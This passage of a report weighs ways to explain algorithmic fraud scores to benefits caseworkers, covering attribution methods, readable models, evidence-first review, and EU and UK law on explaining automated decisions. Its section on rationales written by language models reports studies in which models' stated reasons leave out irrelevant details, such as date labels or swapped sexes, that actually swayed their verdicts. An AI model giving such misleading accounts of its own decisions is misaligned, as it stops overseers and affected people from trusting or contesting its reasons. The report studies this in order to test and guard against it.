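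Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, which makes it less alarming. In log-odds, the simplest gradient method applied to the benefits formula would return the weights, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.8, and rank the change of address first for everyone. A Shapley value that compares the claimant with people once picked by hand ranks the late report first. Both describe the formula correctly. The way people chose between conflicting explanations is more alarming. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of such explanations, 86 per cent of responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or amounted to not knowing what to do.

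Tests of which explanation is more faithful, meaning which better reports what produced the score, can also give conflicting results. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three accepted tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test, sufficiency, keeps only the inputs an explanation names and checks whether the score stays high. Another, comprehensiveness, removes those inputs and checks whether the score falls.

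Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict even in a simple model. Suppose a formula gives a score of 0.60 if a payslip or a bank statement is missing, 0.71 if the claimant has also reported his income late, and 0.12 for a late report alone. A claimant with all three problems scores 0.71. "Missing payslip" rates high on sufficiency, because that problem alone gives 0.60, but it fails on comprehensiveness, because the missing bank statement keeps the score at 0.71 without it. "Late report" rates low on sufficiency, because it gives only 0.12 on its own, but it rates higher on comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the score to 0.60.

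Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete standard, and that an organisation must complete it according to the explanation's purpose. Comprehensiveness is more useful to a caseworker looking for a wrong record that could undo a flag. I expect few offices have considered this.

### Models that people can read

It may be a mistake to use a model that needs a separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that designers should instead build models people can understand. An explanation that matched a complicated model in every case would be as complicated as the model, so an explanation simple enough to read must be wrong in some cases, and the reviewer can't tell which. Even Lundberg and Lee, whose method exists to explain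 complicated models, write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

The usual objection is that simple models are less accurate. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) replies that it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever need a black box, and adds that most people never try to build the alternative. An office can settle this for its own claims by building both kinds of model and testing them on the same past cases. If the simple model is as accurate, the objection fails. If it is less accurate, London's point about aspirin applies, and the office has to decide how many extra wrong decisions it will accept in return for a formula that its staff can read.

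Readability solves only part of the problem, however. The invented formula has three inputs and fits on one line, but it still produced three different main reasons. Under Rudin's approach, the office can avoid choosing one by showing the caseworker the whole formula. That works with three inputs and might work with ten. Rotterdam's model had 315, and a list of 315 weights would be transparent but almost useless to a caseworker with many claims to review.

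### When a language model writes the explanation

Some systems now produce a score and a written rationale together. A language model might read a claim and return 0.71, followed by a paragraph about irregular income and inconsistent dates. The rationale is dangerous partly because it reads much more like a colleague's reasoning than a list of log-odds does.

A language model generates text piece by piece, with each piece depending on what came before. If the score comes first, the paragraph that follows will tend to fit both the claim and the score, but it can leave out whatever influenced the score. If the paragraph comes first, it can influence the score, but so can everything else in the claim. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking a model to explain itself may change its decisions, so an office that switches rationales on should retest its scores.

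*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) offers a usable definition of a faithful explanation. When a detail is inserted into a case, the explanation mentions that detail if and only if it changed the decision.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran a test like this on six models that pick the better of two pieces of writing. They attached an irrelevant label to each piece, such as a date of 1950 on one and 2025 on the other, and then swapped the labels. When GPT-4o judged answers to factual questions, the swap changed how often it chose the first answer by 30 percentage points, but the dates never appeared in its written reasons. When Claude 3 Haiku judged creative writing, the shift was 71 points, again with no mention in the reasons.

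Gemma 3 and Qwen3 were exceptions on the factual questions, where they mentioned the dates in 46 and 57 per cent of their reasons. The dates still swayed their verdicts, and both models almost never mentioned them on creative writing. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had earlier found no mentions in any condition it tested. These models are now old, and each condition used only 100 pairs, but the gap between 71 and zero is far too large to be noise. In a benefits office, the equivalent would be a model that scores handwritten letters as riskier and then explains the score with a sensible paragraph about income.

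More recent models give some grounds for optimism. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model made a yes-or-no judgement about a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. A second model then predicted, with and without the explanation, what the first would decide if one or two details of the case were different. If explanations describe what drives a model's decisions, they should improve these predictions.

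They did, for every model. Mayne and colleagues measure the improvement as a share of the largest one possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had reached the same answer, even when those models were stronger. The explanations therefore seem to contain some information about how the model decides.

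But between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five predictor models got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

Rationales can be informative on average and still omit the influence that matters most. A caseworker who reads many of them may learn roughly how the model treats late reports but not that handwriting affects the score. The office can test for such influences itself by changing one irrelevant detail in a few hundred claims, scoring them again, and counting how often the score changes and how often the rationale mentions that detail as a reason.

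It may also help to have the model write its notes before it scores. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five small models pairs of summaries with false labels about who had written them, then revealed the true labels. The models changed between 76 and 85 per cent of their verdicts. Telling them to consider criteria such as accuracy and completeness before deciding made almost no difference. When they had to write notes with quotations first, then score using only those notes, they changed between 5 and 22 per cent. The summaries mostly said the same thing in different words, and this procedure produced many more ties, which probably accounts for some of the improvement. The paper also reports no confidence intervals. Still, the difference is large, and a reviewer can also look up the quotations.

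### A correct explanation of a wrong score

Suppose the office solves all of these problems and the caseworker gets a completely faithful explanation of the score. The claimant has never moved, but a computer matched his file to someone with the same name who moved in March. The explanation lists "recent change of address" as the main reason for the score. This is accurate, because the formula did use that information.

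The most serious objection to relying on explanations is that they show why the model produced a score of 0.71, but the caseworker has to decide whether the claim is wrong. In this office, the 71 flagged claims with errors get the same explanation as the 29 without.

Supporters of this view reply that the explanation shows the reviewer which records to check, as it did with the employment agency that looked like three employers. Here the tenancy agreement shows that he has lived in the same flat for six years, so she corrects the record, the score falls to 0.43 and the flag is removed.

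How much this helps depends on how often the records are wrong. Suppose that 10 of the 29 correct claims were flagged because of a wrong record, and that the records for the 71 claims with errors are all accurate. A caseworker who checks every input will clear those 10 and cut the wrong stops from 29 to 19. The other 19 claimants did move, report late and work for three employers, but their claims are still correct, and no explanation of the score will help her find them. She will clear the first 10 only if she opens the records, and whether caseworkers do so has to be tested by experiment.

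The order of the explanation may also lead her to check the wrong record first. The change of address contributes most to the score, but removing any one of the three factors would cancel the flag. She should therefore start with the record that is most likely to be wrong, or quickest to check. If the computer often counts one employment agency as several employers, she should start with the employer count, which is last on the list.

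With only three inputs, she could do all this from a printed checklist, and the weights would add very little. An attribution is much more useful when a model has 315 inputs and she has time to check five. But Krishna and colleagues found signs that methods disagree more on more complex models with more inputs, so she would rely on the attribution most where it is hardest to trust. She would also still have to open the records for those five inputs to find out whether the claim was wrong.

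## The view that reviewers should see evidence rather than a verdict

Supporters of a third view would show the caseworker the tenancy agreement and the payslips instead of the score, since she has to open those documents anyway. The model can still search the file, pull out the relevant pages and line up the dates, but the caseworker draws the conclusion.

Some people hold this view because of how reviewers think, and others because of what reviewers can check. The two arguments imply slightly different designs for the reviewer's screen, and the second argument has better experimental support.

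### Bluster and Prudence

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends that advice, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, three chose Bluster. Yet most decision software works like Bluster, including software that gives reasons for its recommendations.

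Miller calls his alternative evaluative AI. The system narrows the possibilities to a short list without recommending one. The reviewer chooses one to examine, and the system shows her the evidence for and against it. In Miller's example, a skin lesion could be any of seven things, and the screen highlights three. A doctor who picks basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's colour, scarring and position on the back support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it. She can then do the same for melanoma.

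The main reason to expect this to work is that people tend to fixate on an answer they are given. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it, which Bluster never offers for its own recommendation.

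For the claim that scored 0.71, the caseworker might consider three possibilities:

- **The claimant understated his income.** His March payslips come to £1,400 and he declared £900. Against this, a letter from his employer says that £500 of the March pay was holiday pay, which he had already declared in February.
- **The office's records are wrong.** His "three employers" share one company number, and his tenancy agreement is six years old although the file shows a move in March. Against this, his bank also has a new address for him.
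- **The claim is correct but unusual.** He reported his income late, but his payslip is dated two days after the deadline.

She can check every line against a document, and she doesn't need to know that a model scored the claim.

### A test with house prices

In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues asked 302 people recruited online whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw facts such as the house's age and location. One group also saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. The second saw that evidence without the prediction, and the third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, again without the prediction.

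The evidence was a set of ratings calculated from past sales, and so closer to an attribution than to a payslip. The ratings used a measure called the weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log (how common the fact is if the hypothesis is true / how common it is if the hypothesis is false)

A fact that is 2.4 times as common among correct claims as among claims with errors brings a score of 0.71 down to even odds. It has a weight of about 0.9 in favour of the claim being correct.

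People who saw the prediction agreed with it in 74 per cent of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 53 per cent for those who saw the evidence on all three prices. The first group also disagreed with fewer of the correct predictions (18 per cent against 24 per cent). Both groups took about 18 minutes. The group that saw the evidence for one unnamed price disagreed with 41 per cent of the model's correct predictions, probably because they couldn't tell what the evidence was supposed to show.

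These results favour evaluative AI more than results from most offices would. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, which favours any screen that makes people follow the model less. In the benefits office, the model is right about 71 of every 100 flagged claims. If caseworkers overrelied and underrelied on it at the same rates as the people in the study, they would make about 34 mistakes per 100 claims with the prediction and 33 without it. If the model were right more than about 76 times in 100, hiding the prediction would lead to more mistakes than showing it.

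The evidence for one house was also misleading, a problem that no layout can fix. All of it supported a medium price, and much of it counted strongly against a high one. The true price was high, but every participant chose medium. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) still describes a long-term research agenda, so the approach is not yet proven.

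### Answers that a person can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. Its best example is a maze. If a program reports only that there is a way out, you must either trust it or solve the maze yourself. If it also draws the path, you can trace the line in a few seconds. If the line goes through a wall, you ignore the program and solve it yourself.

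Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, it hardly matters whether an explanation reports what produced the score, though the previous view requires this. A made-up rationale that points to a real payslip is more useful to the caseworker than an accurate list of weights.

When checking is easy, even a bad model can help. Take someone who is right 80 per cent of the time on her own and a model that is right only 10 per cent of the time. If she can always tell when the model is right, she accepts those answers and works out the rest herself:

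0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier experimental results by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the answer. In all five where it did, the person and the model together beat either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not, and in the remaining three, they performed just as well without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the results after they were known, and whether an explanation allows verification is partly a matter of judgement.

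Many scores fail this test whatever explanation comes with them, because they predict events that haven't happened yet. No document can show whether a prisoner will reoffend or a borrower will default. The benefits office, by contrast, wants to know whether a claim already contains an error, and a payslip for £1,400 next to a declaration of £900 comes close to settling that. But a caseworker can confirm an error more easily than she can clear a claim, because payslips that match the declaration don't prove that the claimant has no other job. Similarly, a path that hits a wall in the maze doesn't prove that there is no way out. An office that wants caseworkers to clear claims as well as confirm errors has to decide how much checking is enough.

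### Checking sentences written by AI

The best experiment on this view is in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind. It used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to real users. Trained fact-checkers had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The researchers built a model that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured the model's confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority verdict.

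The model was right about 87.7 per cent of the sentences. People recruited online, who could search the web but had no help from the model, were right 75.1 per cent of the time, or 80.6 per cent by majority vote on each sentence. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the model was right only 60.5 per cent of the time and the majority vote 71.3 per cent. Jain and colleagues therefore sent those 280 sentences to people and used the model's answers for the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

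Next they asked what those people should see. They split a new round of raters into ten groups averaging 72 people. One group worked unaided, eight saw different parts of the model's output, and one saw a debate. The table gives the percentage of correct ratings on the 280 sentences for five of the groups.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
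| Search results | 68.7 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3 | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| All of that plus reasoning and judgments | 69.8 | 86 | About 45 |
| Debate | 64.9 | No clear change | No clear change |

The "about 45" is calculated from the other figures in its row. One chart caption in the paper gives unaided accuracy as 69.3 per cent, but the appendix gives 67.3, which also fits the split between right and wrong cases.

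Quoted evidence helped raters when the model was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the model's reasoning and judgments helped even more when the model was right, but when it was wrong, raters did much worse than people with no help. This overreliance cancelled most of the benefit because the model got about four in ten of these sentences wrong.

The finding about overreliance is more secure than the finding that evidence helps. If the display had no effect, a drop in overreliance that large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. The benefit of evidence had a p-value of 0.023, but Jain and colleagues compared nine displays with the unaided group. Even if none of the nine had any effect, the chance of at least one result that strong would be roughly one in five. Evidence also did not significantly beat the fuller display overall. *Enhancing Understanding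 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers some support, reporting lower overreliance when a language model listed its sources.

The debate group saw a complete argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. Of the ten displays, this was the closest to Miller's Prudence. Raters in this group had the lowest accuracy, though not significantly lower than those with no help. The model had no training in arguing both sides, and many raters may have ignored the arguments because they were twice as long as the next longest display. Still, the result suggests that quotations help because people can check them, and that setting out both sides adds little by itself.

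### Which cases to send to people

Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings with quoted evidence, took a majority vote on each of the 280 sentences, and left the rest to the model. Overall accuracy reached 91.3 per cent, compared with 87.7 per cent for the model alone. This is an example of complementary performance, which is rare when the model is better than the people.

Some of the improvement over 89.3 per cent may come from practice rather than from seeing the evidence, because the researchers opened this round to people who had taken part before. They also chose the cutoff of 0.62 using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which tends to slightly overstate accuracy.

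A benefits office that copied the cutoff would stop payments on claims scoring 0.71 without review, because the model is 71 per cent confident that they contain an error. Caseworkers would instead receive claims with exactly two of the three factors, which score between 0.43 and 0.52 and currently go through unflagged. The office should find out where its caseworkers are more accurate than the model and set its cutoff accordingly. If they get 79 out of 100 claims right at a score of 0.71, as in the first table of this report, those claims should go to them. The cutoff should also allow for the unequal harm of the two kinds of mistake.

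### When raters had practised

In a later wave, Jain and colleagues invited back the whole pool of raters, many of whom had by then done a lot of fact-checking. On the 280 sentences, unaided raters were right 74.1 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the earlier group with evidence. Evidence no longer made a significant difference to accuracy. The full display, with reasoning, judgments and confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0 per cent.

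When the researchers again left the confident cases to the model and took a majority vote on the rest, they got 90.3 per cent with unaided raters and 90.5 per cent with raters who saw evidence. So practised raters were still useful, but they did not need the assistant.

The experiment suggests that an experienced caseworker with the full file, who practises every day, may gain little from a model that picks out pages for her. It doesn't show that she could do without the evidence. Even the unaided raters could search the web, so the assistant mostly saved raters from looking for things they could have found themselves. A caseworker can't search the web for a claimant's payslips. If the office doesn't give them to her, she has to decide without them, and the experiment didn't measure how much worse her decisions would be.

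### A list of faults

An earlier project gave reviewers something between evidence and a verdict. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model called CriticGPT to find faults in code written by ChatGPT. Each comment consisted of a quoted passage of code and a description of the problem. To train and test the model, contractors planted subtle bugs and described them, so the researchers knew what a good critique should find.

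CriticGPT caught far more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the code alone, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they wrote more thorough critiques than they did unaided and included fewer imaginary bugs than the model did. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. The combination was no more thorough than the model alone, so the contractors helped mainly by removing false alarms.

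McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, a second reviewer agreed in 24 per cent of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second reviewers lowered the rating of "flawless" answers by that much in only 6 per cent of cases. Part of this gap must come from selection, because the 24 per cent covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem. The result shows that the critic is good at choosing which answers to review again, but not how much its critiques improve the second review.

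A benefits office could use a list of faults in the same way, with entries such as "March payslips total £1,400; declaration says £900". If each entry links to a document, the caseworker can easily dismiss an imaginary fault. But the list would only include evidence against the claim. It would leave out the employer's letter about holiday pay, so the office would need a second list of everything in the file that supports the claim. The study also judged the critiques that people wrote, and did not test whether those people made better decisions to accept or reject the code.

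### Who chooses the evidence

The model can influence the caseworker without showing her a verdict, because it selects what she reads. If it shows the March payslips but not the employer's letter, she will probably stop payment even though everything on her screen is true. Accurate quotation doesn't prevent this, and expertise may not either. *VArify* (2026) describes a study in which specialists trusted a language model's wrong answers too much when helpful-looking diagrams accompanied them.

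The office can reduce the problem by showing the reviewer the same types of document for every claim, whatever its score, and letting her open the whole file. Sometimes the file alone may be best. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers using a PDF, and some also had one of two aids. One aid, an explanation by a language model, led people to miss errors. On complex answers in the form of lists or summaries, accuracy was, if anything, slightly lower with either aid than with the PDF alone.

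Hiding the score is also difficult, because in the invented office the referral itself shows that a claim was flagged. The office could mix in other claims, as DWP does. If it added one randomly chosen unflagged claim for every flagged one, about 43 per cent of the claims on the caseworker's desk would contain an error, and she couldn't tell which ones had been flagged. Her workload would double, but she would also catch errors that the formula misses.

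Reading takes time, and every display in the DeepMind study made raters slower. Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, but benefits reviews are frequent as well as high-stakes. If a caseworker needs 20 minutes to read each file, 100 flagged claims take her about 33 hours. If her review prevents eight mistakes, she spends about four hours for each one prevented. That seems worthwhile when the mistake would leave someone without an income, but not when the error is £4.

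The view is least useful when a score rests on many weak signals. Suppose a model uses 60 facts about a claimant, each of which raises the odds of an error by 5 per cent. Together they raise his score from 0.12 to about 0.72, yet no single fact would persuade a sensible person that there was an error. A defender of the tested score would say that a caseworker should trust the number here because she can't add up 60 small effects in her head. If payslips exist, the office can use the score to decide which files to open and let her judge the payslips. If the score predicts something that hasn't happened yet, the office has to rely on how accurate the score has been in the past or decide not to act on it.

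Finally, none of the participants in these experiments were caseworkers. The house-price and fact-checking studies recruited people online, who had no authority over anyone's income and no manager counting their decisions. A caseworker knows more about payslips than those participants knew about houses, but she may also have 30 files waiting. An office could run its own trial by giving some caseworkers the documents alone and others the documents with the score, then having a separate team establish the facts of each claim. It could also test whether to ask caseworkers for their judgement before showing them the score.

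## The view that the affected person is owed reasons

Suppose the office runs that trial and finds that caseworkers make the same number of mistakes whichever screen they use. It might then pick the cheapest screen, which shows only the score. In its letter to the man whose payment stops, the office could truthfully write "our model gave your claim 0.71", but he wouldn't know what the office thinks he did, which rule it thinks he broke, or which document might prove him right.

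On the fourth view, the office has wronged him even if his claim did contain an error. People who hold this view can fully agree with the defenders of the tested score about accuracy. They think an office with power over someone's income must justify its decisions to that person, and that a better model doesn't remove this duty.

### Why accuracy might not be enough

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases the duty to give reasons on what she calls informed self-advocacy. This is people's ability to look after their own interests inside institutions that have power over them and that they can't easily leave. Before a decision, they need to know the rules so they can plan around them. Afterwards, they need to know how the institution applied the rules to them so they can spot a mistake, object to the rule itself or act differently next time.

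A claimant who knows that the office compares payslips with declarations can keep his payslips and declare the right figure. If he knows only that some combination of facts produces a flag, he can't do much about it. This applies to the 29 claimants whose claims contain no error and also to the 71 whose claims do, because those 71 still have to decide whether to appeal against the amount and what to put on the next form.

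The argument that a claimant is owed reasons is much stronger when a benefits office stops his payments than when it opens a file on him. If the office reads his payslips while it keeps paying him, he has little to plan around or contest. The argument also applies better to a benefits office than to a shop, because he can't take his claim to a competitor.

Reuben Binns, a computer scientist, gives a different argument in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), which is about individual justice, meaning deciding each case on its own merits rather than by generalising from other cases. Suppose the claimant reported his income late because he was in hospital. The office could add hospital stays to its formula, but the formula would then treat him like the average late reporter who had been in hospital. There will always be another fact that nobody thought to include, and on Binns's account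 only human judgement can respond to such facts.

Caseworkers generalise too. They believe a hospital letter partly because such letters are usually genuine. When they consider each case individually, two people with identical facts can also get different answers from different caseworkers, and Binns recognises that individual justice can conflict with consistency. But the research on experts and formulas doesn't refute him, because it compares their predictions. Whether a hospital stay excuses a late form is not a prediction, and it can't be settled by looking at past claims.

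Courts imposed similar duties on human officials long before offices used scores. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about welfare payments in New York, the US Supreme Court held that officials must give a recipient timely notice of their reasons, and a chance to answer them in person, before they end the payments. The Court also said that the decision-maker should state the reasons for the decision and the evidence it relied on.

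English law has no general duty to give reasons, but judges impose one where fairness requires it. In *Doody* (1993), the House of Lords held that prisoners serving mandatory life sentences were entitled to know why the Home Secretary had set their minimum terms. In *South Bucks v Porter* (2004), a planning case, it held that reasons can be short but must be intelligible and adequate, so that the reader can see why the official reached his conclusions on the main disputed points. A score of 0.71, given as the only reason, would fail that test even if the model were accurate.

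### People invent reasons too

One objection is that people often make up their reasons after the fact. In an experiment that the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none of them mentioned position as a reason. Similarly, the language models' explanations left out the date that had swayed their verdicts. A caseworker could also stop a payment because of the score and then search the file for a payslip to cite in the letter.

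The best reply is that a decision letter is meant to justify the decision, not to describe the caseworker's thinking. The sample letter about the March payslips makes three claims that other people can check: what the claimant earned, what he declared, and that the rules allow a suspension. If all three are true and the rule covers a gap of that size, the suspension is justified, however the caseworker came to it. If one is false, the claimant can point to the error, which he couldn't do with a caseworker's hunch, and an appeal body can overturn the decision.

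John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) asked whether people hold algorithms to a stricter standard than they hold each other. On the view that the affected person is owed reasons, the same standard applies to people and algorithms. Neither a caseworker's bad feeling about a claim nor a score of 0.71 is a reason for stopping it.

The reply doesn't deal with unfairness that shows up only across many cases. Suppose caseworkers search hard for discrepancies when the claimant is an agency worker and barely look when he isn't. Every letter could be correct and the pattern would still be unfair. The office would have to compare how it treats different groups to detect this, much as it has to test whether handwriting influences a language model.

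Requiring reasons can also lead to more mistakes. Suppose 100 claims score 0.95, 95 of them contain an error, and the documents prove the error in only 60. An office that follows the score stops all 100 and makes 5 mistakes, while an office that stops only the claims it can justify makes 35, all of them overpayments. Judged only by total harm, the second policy is better only if wrongly stopping a payment is more than seven times as bad as wrongly continuing one.

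A supporter of this view would probably reply that the office may not take away someone's income on grounds it can't state to him, even if the benefits of doing so outweigh the harms. That seems right when he has nothing else to live on. It is harder to accept for a small supplement that he could easily repay. As models get more accurate, the office also misses more correct decisions by not acting on scores it can't explain.

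### A phone contract for 10 euros

The European Union gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. Its main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the leading ruling on what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment to her. The agency went to court, arguing that it had told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret.

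The agency had sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court held that she couldn't understand from this how the agency had arrived at her score. The score suggested that her credit standing was very good, whereas the assessment behind the refusal implied that she couldn't afford 10 euros a month. The agency seemed to have explained a different result from the one that led to the refusal of her contract.

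CK had won, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. It had given her nothing new since the ruling. She went to court again, and this time the judges appointed an expert to work out exactly what the agency owed her. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
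- the mathematical formula that produced the score;
- the value the agency had given her on each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when everyone in one age band gets the same number of points.

The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the explanation. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the opinion Richard de la Tour (2024) gave as Advocate General before the court ruled, describes a demand for at least 25 comparable cases with the names left in. Such a list would have exposed other people's finances to CK.

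The expert's four items would fill a booklet for a model like Rotterdam's but would fit on half a page for the invented benefits office. The half page would contain three facts about the claimant, one line of arithmetic, a value of 1 for each factor, and definitions of "recent" and "late".

### What the court decided

The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list. Its binding answers are in two operative paragraphs. Under the first, CK can require the agency to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Under the second, an agency that thinks the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give that information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much CK may see.

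The court reasoned that sending someone a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the model doesn't excuse the agency from explaining it. The court suggested that the Austrian judges could accept a counterfactual explanation, in which the agency tells CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. It also held that Austria could not have a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret was involved, because someone has to balance the interests in each case.

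The court left the Austrian judges to decide whether a counterfactual is always enough. It rejected only the "mere communication" of a complex formula, so people may still be shown a formula in some cases. For a model with three inputs, the formula and two sentences of explanation might be the clearest answer.

The words "actually applied" matter more than either point because they require the explanation to be faithful to how the score was produced. If the claimant's handwriting had raised his score and the office sent him a sensible paragraph about income, it would not have explained the procedure it actually applied. The CJEU held that if the Austrian judges confirmed the mismatch in CK's case, the agency had to explain the difference between the two results.

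The court also distinguished the explanation from a person's right to see their data and check that it is correct. The claimant whom a computer confused with a namesake needs both. He learns from the explanation that a change of address counted against him, but he has to see the data to learn that the office has his namesake's address.

Both courts treated the explanation as a means to an end. People have a right to give their point of view on an automated decision and to contest it, and the CJEU reasoned that they can't use that right properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. This reasoning is close to Vredenburgh's argument, but it still concerns an account of how the score came about, which can be clear without justifying the refusal.

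### When the score is already the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR provides special protections for decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. According to the text on gesetzefinden.at (2026), a lower court held that the duty to explain the logic behind a decision exists only where Article 22 applies, in a case that reached Austria's highest administrative court in June 2026. An office might therefore hope to avoid the duty by having a caseworker give the final approval.

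Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* summarises the facts of *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved. A man whose credit application had failed because of his SCHUFA score asked how the scoring worked and asked for his data to be erased. The German court asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision, even though a lender refuses the loan.

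The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasoning that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, and that treating the score as mere preparation would have left a gap in people's protection. The agency that produced the score could have said that it hadn't refused anyone, and the lender could have said that it didn't know how the score worked.

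The court set no rate of agreement between reviewers and a score above which the score counts as the decision, and a high rate may only mean that the score is usually right. A hypothetical office that does its own scoring cannot attribute the decision to another organisation. Whether its score counts as the decision depends on what the caseworker does between seeing the flag and stopping the payment.

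Two later cases about work suggest what judges look for in human review. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had closed because it suspected fraud. A lower court had accepted Uber's argument that a specialist team made the decisions. The appeal judges found that the human contribution was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown the team's qualifications or that anyone had talked to the drivers.

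The other case concerned a tool that Austria's employment service developed to score job seekers' prospects. The data protection authority banned it in 2020. Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that a federal court found no breach, because advisers kept full authority over their decisions. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London councils, lists the controls that persuaded the judges. The service trained advisers to make their own assessments, routinely scrutinised results, kept records and discussed outcomes with job seekers, who also had a right to independent review.

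Those are good controls, but they describe what advisers were supposed to do. The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* reports that the service had to delete the tool's data after the ban and that the project has ended permanently, so nobody will learn how often advisers would have departed from the score. In the similar Polish system, managers sometimes forbade overrides that the rules allowed.

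### Legal tests of a human review

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026. The new Article 22A, in the UK GDPR chapter *Rights of the data subject*, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which includes using personal data to predict someone's behaviour or finances. If a decision is solely automated and significant, Article 22C requires the organisation to inform the person about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

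The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, explained the test in draft guidance in March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a human reviewer should:

- review the decision at a point where she can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
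- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should check every decision before it takes effect, and the organisation should record how she did so. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The ICO treats a system that sets a benefit from a profile as solely automated, and contrasts it with a personnel manager who reads the clocking-in data before she warns an employee about lateness.

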